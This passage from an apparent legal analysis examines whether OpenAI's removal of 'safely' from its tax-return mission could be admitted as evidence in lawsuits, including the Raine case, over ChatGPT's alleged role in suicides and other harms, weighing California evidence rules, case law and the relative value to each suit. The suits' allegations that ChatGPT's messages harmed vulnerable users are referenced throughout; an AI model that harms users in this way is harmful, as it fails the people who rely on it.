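Under section 210 of California's Evidence Code, evidence is relevant if it has any reasonable tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. The deletion of "safely" probably meets this test for punitive damages, as slight evidence of what OpenAI's leaders valued, but it is hard to see how it meets the test for a design defect.

Section 352 is a bigger obstacle. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Unfair prejudice means that jurors may react emotionally instead of weighing the facts, not merely that the evidence hurts one side. In a trial over a teenager's death, learning that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission could easily have that effect. OpenAI would also be entitled to respond, and might spend a day or more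 taking the jury through nine tax returns, the Charter and the restructuring, none of which would show what ChatGPT told Adam. A judge could reasonably exclude evidence of the deletion.

This matters less for the UCL claim. In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court confirmed that judges decide such claims without a jury, and a judge is less likely than a jury to give a striking headline too much weight.

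The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court to prove that they are true, should not keep the returns out of evidence. Section 1220 makes an exception for a party's own statements when the other side uses them against it. The plaintiffs may not need the exception, because they would use the old mission to show that OpenAI had made a commitment, not to prove that its AI benefits humanity.

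OpenAI might also invoke section 1151, the rule on later safety measures. If a shopkeeper puts a rail on a staircase after a customer falls, the customer can't use the rail to prove the shopkeeper was negligent. Otherwise people might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. OpenAI changed its tax return after most of the injuries in these suits, so the timing fits the rule.

The rule on subsequent remedial measures covers only precautions that would have made the injury less likely if the defendant had taken them earlier. Removing a word from a tax return in 2023 would not have protected anybody. The plaintiffs argue that the change went in the opposite direction, and the law has no reason to encourage companies to drop their safety commitments. In any case, the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability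 claims. The federal version, which would govern the suit by Soelberg's estate, extends to product defects, but it too covers only measures that would have made the harm less likely.

The rule is much more relevant to the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. The Raines could not use the controls to prove negligence, but under *Ault* they could use them in their strict liability claims to show that a safer design was possible.

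The deletion is most likely to come before a jury through the testimony of OpenAI's own witnesses. If one of them says that safety has always been part of the company's mission, the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask why OpenAI removed every mention of it from the mission in its tax return. A judge who had earlier excluded the deletion might well allow it after that testimony, because it would contradict what the witness said. OpenAI's website calls safety "core to our mission", so a witness could easily say the same. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have good reason to prepare their witnesses to talk about specific safeguards instead.

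A plaintiff who does get the return admitted will probably have to remove most of its pages, because a Form 990 consists largely of financial information. Under section 3295(d) of the Civil Code, if a defendant asks, the court must keep evidence of that defendant's finances from the jury until the jury has awarded ordinary damages and found malice, oppression or fraud.

### Three obstacles in the Raine case

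Altman signed the tax return without "safely" more than seven months after Adam Raine died, so it could not have affected him. It can only be evidence of an attitude that OpenAI's leaders already had when he died.

The Raines' best reply is that later conduct can reveal an earlier state of mind. In *Hilliard v. A.H. Robins* (1983), a case about a contraceptive device, the Court of Appeal held that what a company did after an injury can be relevant to whether it consciously disregarded safety. One chapter of the Raines' amended complaint already uses OpenAI's behaviour after they sued as evidence of its "true motivations", and they could add the tax return to that chapter.

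But that chapter already contains something better. On 14 October 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns. He wrote that it had since dealt with the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The post concerns ChatGPT, identifies the risk and announces a decision about the product. The tax return does none of that. (OpenAI can say in its defence that the post shows a company which tightened its safeguards before loosening them.)

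The Raines could also argue that the shorter mission was already in force in 2024, the year OpenAI released GPT-4o, since the return covers that year. The argument is weak because Altman signed a return that included "safely" in November 2024.

The second difficulty is that the nonprofit filed the return, while OpenAI OpCo built and sold ChatGPT. A parent organisation is not liable for its subsidiary just because the same people run both. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court said that courts generally presume such people are acting for whichever company they are serving at the time. On that view, Altman signed the return for the nonprofit, and his signature is not evidence against the business.

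The Raines can answer that they have sued the nonprofit and Altman as well as the business. Punitive damages depend on what Altman knew and wanted, and he had the same priorities as head of the charity and as head of the company. OpenAI also wrote in its returns that its related companies were bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission. These are good answers if Altman chose the new wording, but if a lawyer or an accountant drafted it and he signed without noticing, it proves nothing about his priorities. The Raines could ask him under oath, although OpenAI could probably withhold any legal advice he received about the change.

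The age of the new sentence is the hardest of the three to overcome. OpenAI can say it replaced one description of its purpose with another it had used publicly since about 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Jurors who accept this would have little reason to see the change as a decision about safety.

The Raines could reply that OpenAI copied the mission from its Charter but left out the next sentence, in which it promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". They could also argue that if the shorter mission always included safety, as OpenAI says, then OpenAI accepts that it had committed itself to safety when it released GPT-4o, and the jury can ask whether it acted accordingly. That is slightly awkward for OpenAI, but the answer depends on the testing and the rules for ChatGPT, which the Raines can attack without mentioning the mission.

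### Which suits the wording could help most

The wording would be most useful to the attorneys general of Florida and California. An attorney general suing over deception doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer relied on a statement, so it doesn't matter much that ChatGPT's users never read the tax return.

| Suit | What the wording could add | Main weakness | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
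| Florida | Evidence that OpenAI's claim about safety being "core to our mission" was misleading | OpenAI can say the shorter mission includes safety | Modest |
| California's attorney general | Support for the charge that OpenAI put growth before safety | OpenAI's promises about monitoring and testing are easier to disprove | Modest |
| Raine, Shamblin | Support for existing allegations that the nonprofit betrayed its safety mission | Both deaths came before the deletion | Small |
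| Brooks, Irwin | The same, and the plaintiffs can testify about what they read | Neither claims to have relied on the mission | Small |
| Lacey, Enneking, Fox, Gray, Madden, DeCruise | Background on motive for punitive damages | No reported allegation about the mission to build on | Very small |
| First County Bank, Lyons | Background on motive for punitive damages | Adams was never a customer; Soelberg is not known to have read the mission | Very small |

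Florida could make the best use of the deletion. Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of falsely telling consumers that safety was a core part of its mission. He could add that OpenAI kept telling them this after removing every reference to safety from the mission in its tax return. It would not matter that the return was too obscure for consumers to have seen, because he would be using it to show that a statement on OpenAI's website was misleading.

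California's suit largely avoids the problems of when the tax return was signed and who filed it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, eight months after Altman signed the tax return with the altered mission statement, and the OpenAI Foundation, which filed that return, is a defendant.

Among the private plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin is best placed to use OpenAI's public commitments, because he has already quoted Altman's remark that the company published its charter so that people could hold it accountable. He can also testify about whether he knew of those commitments when he subscribed. The bereaved families can only infer what their relatives had read, unless it appears in the chats. The Shamblins need the wording least, because the last messages ChatGPT sent their son are such strong evidence that an argument over a tax return could distract the jury from them.

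If the lead lawyers in San Francisco put the deletion into a master complaint, it belongs with the allegations about punitive damages. OpenAI could then ask Judge Schulman to strike it as irrelevant, which California allows before trial. He would be more likely to leave it in if the lawyers placed it beside evidence of what Altman knew about GPT-4o and when.
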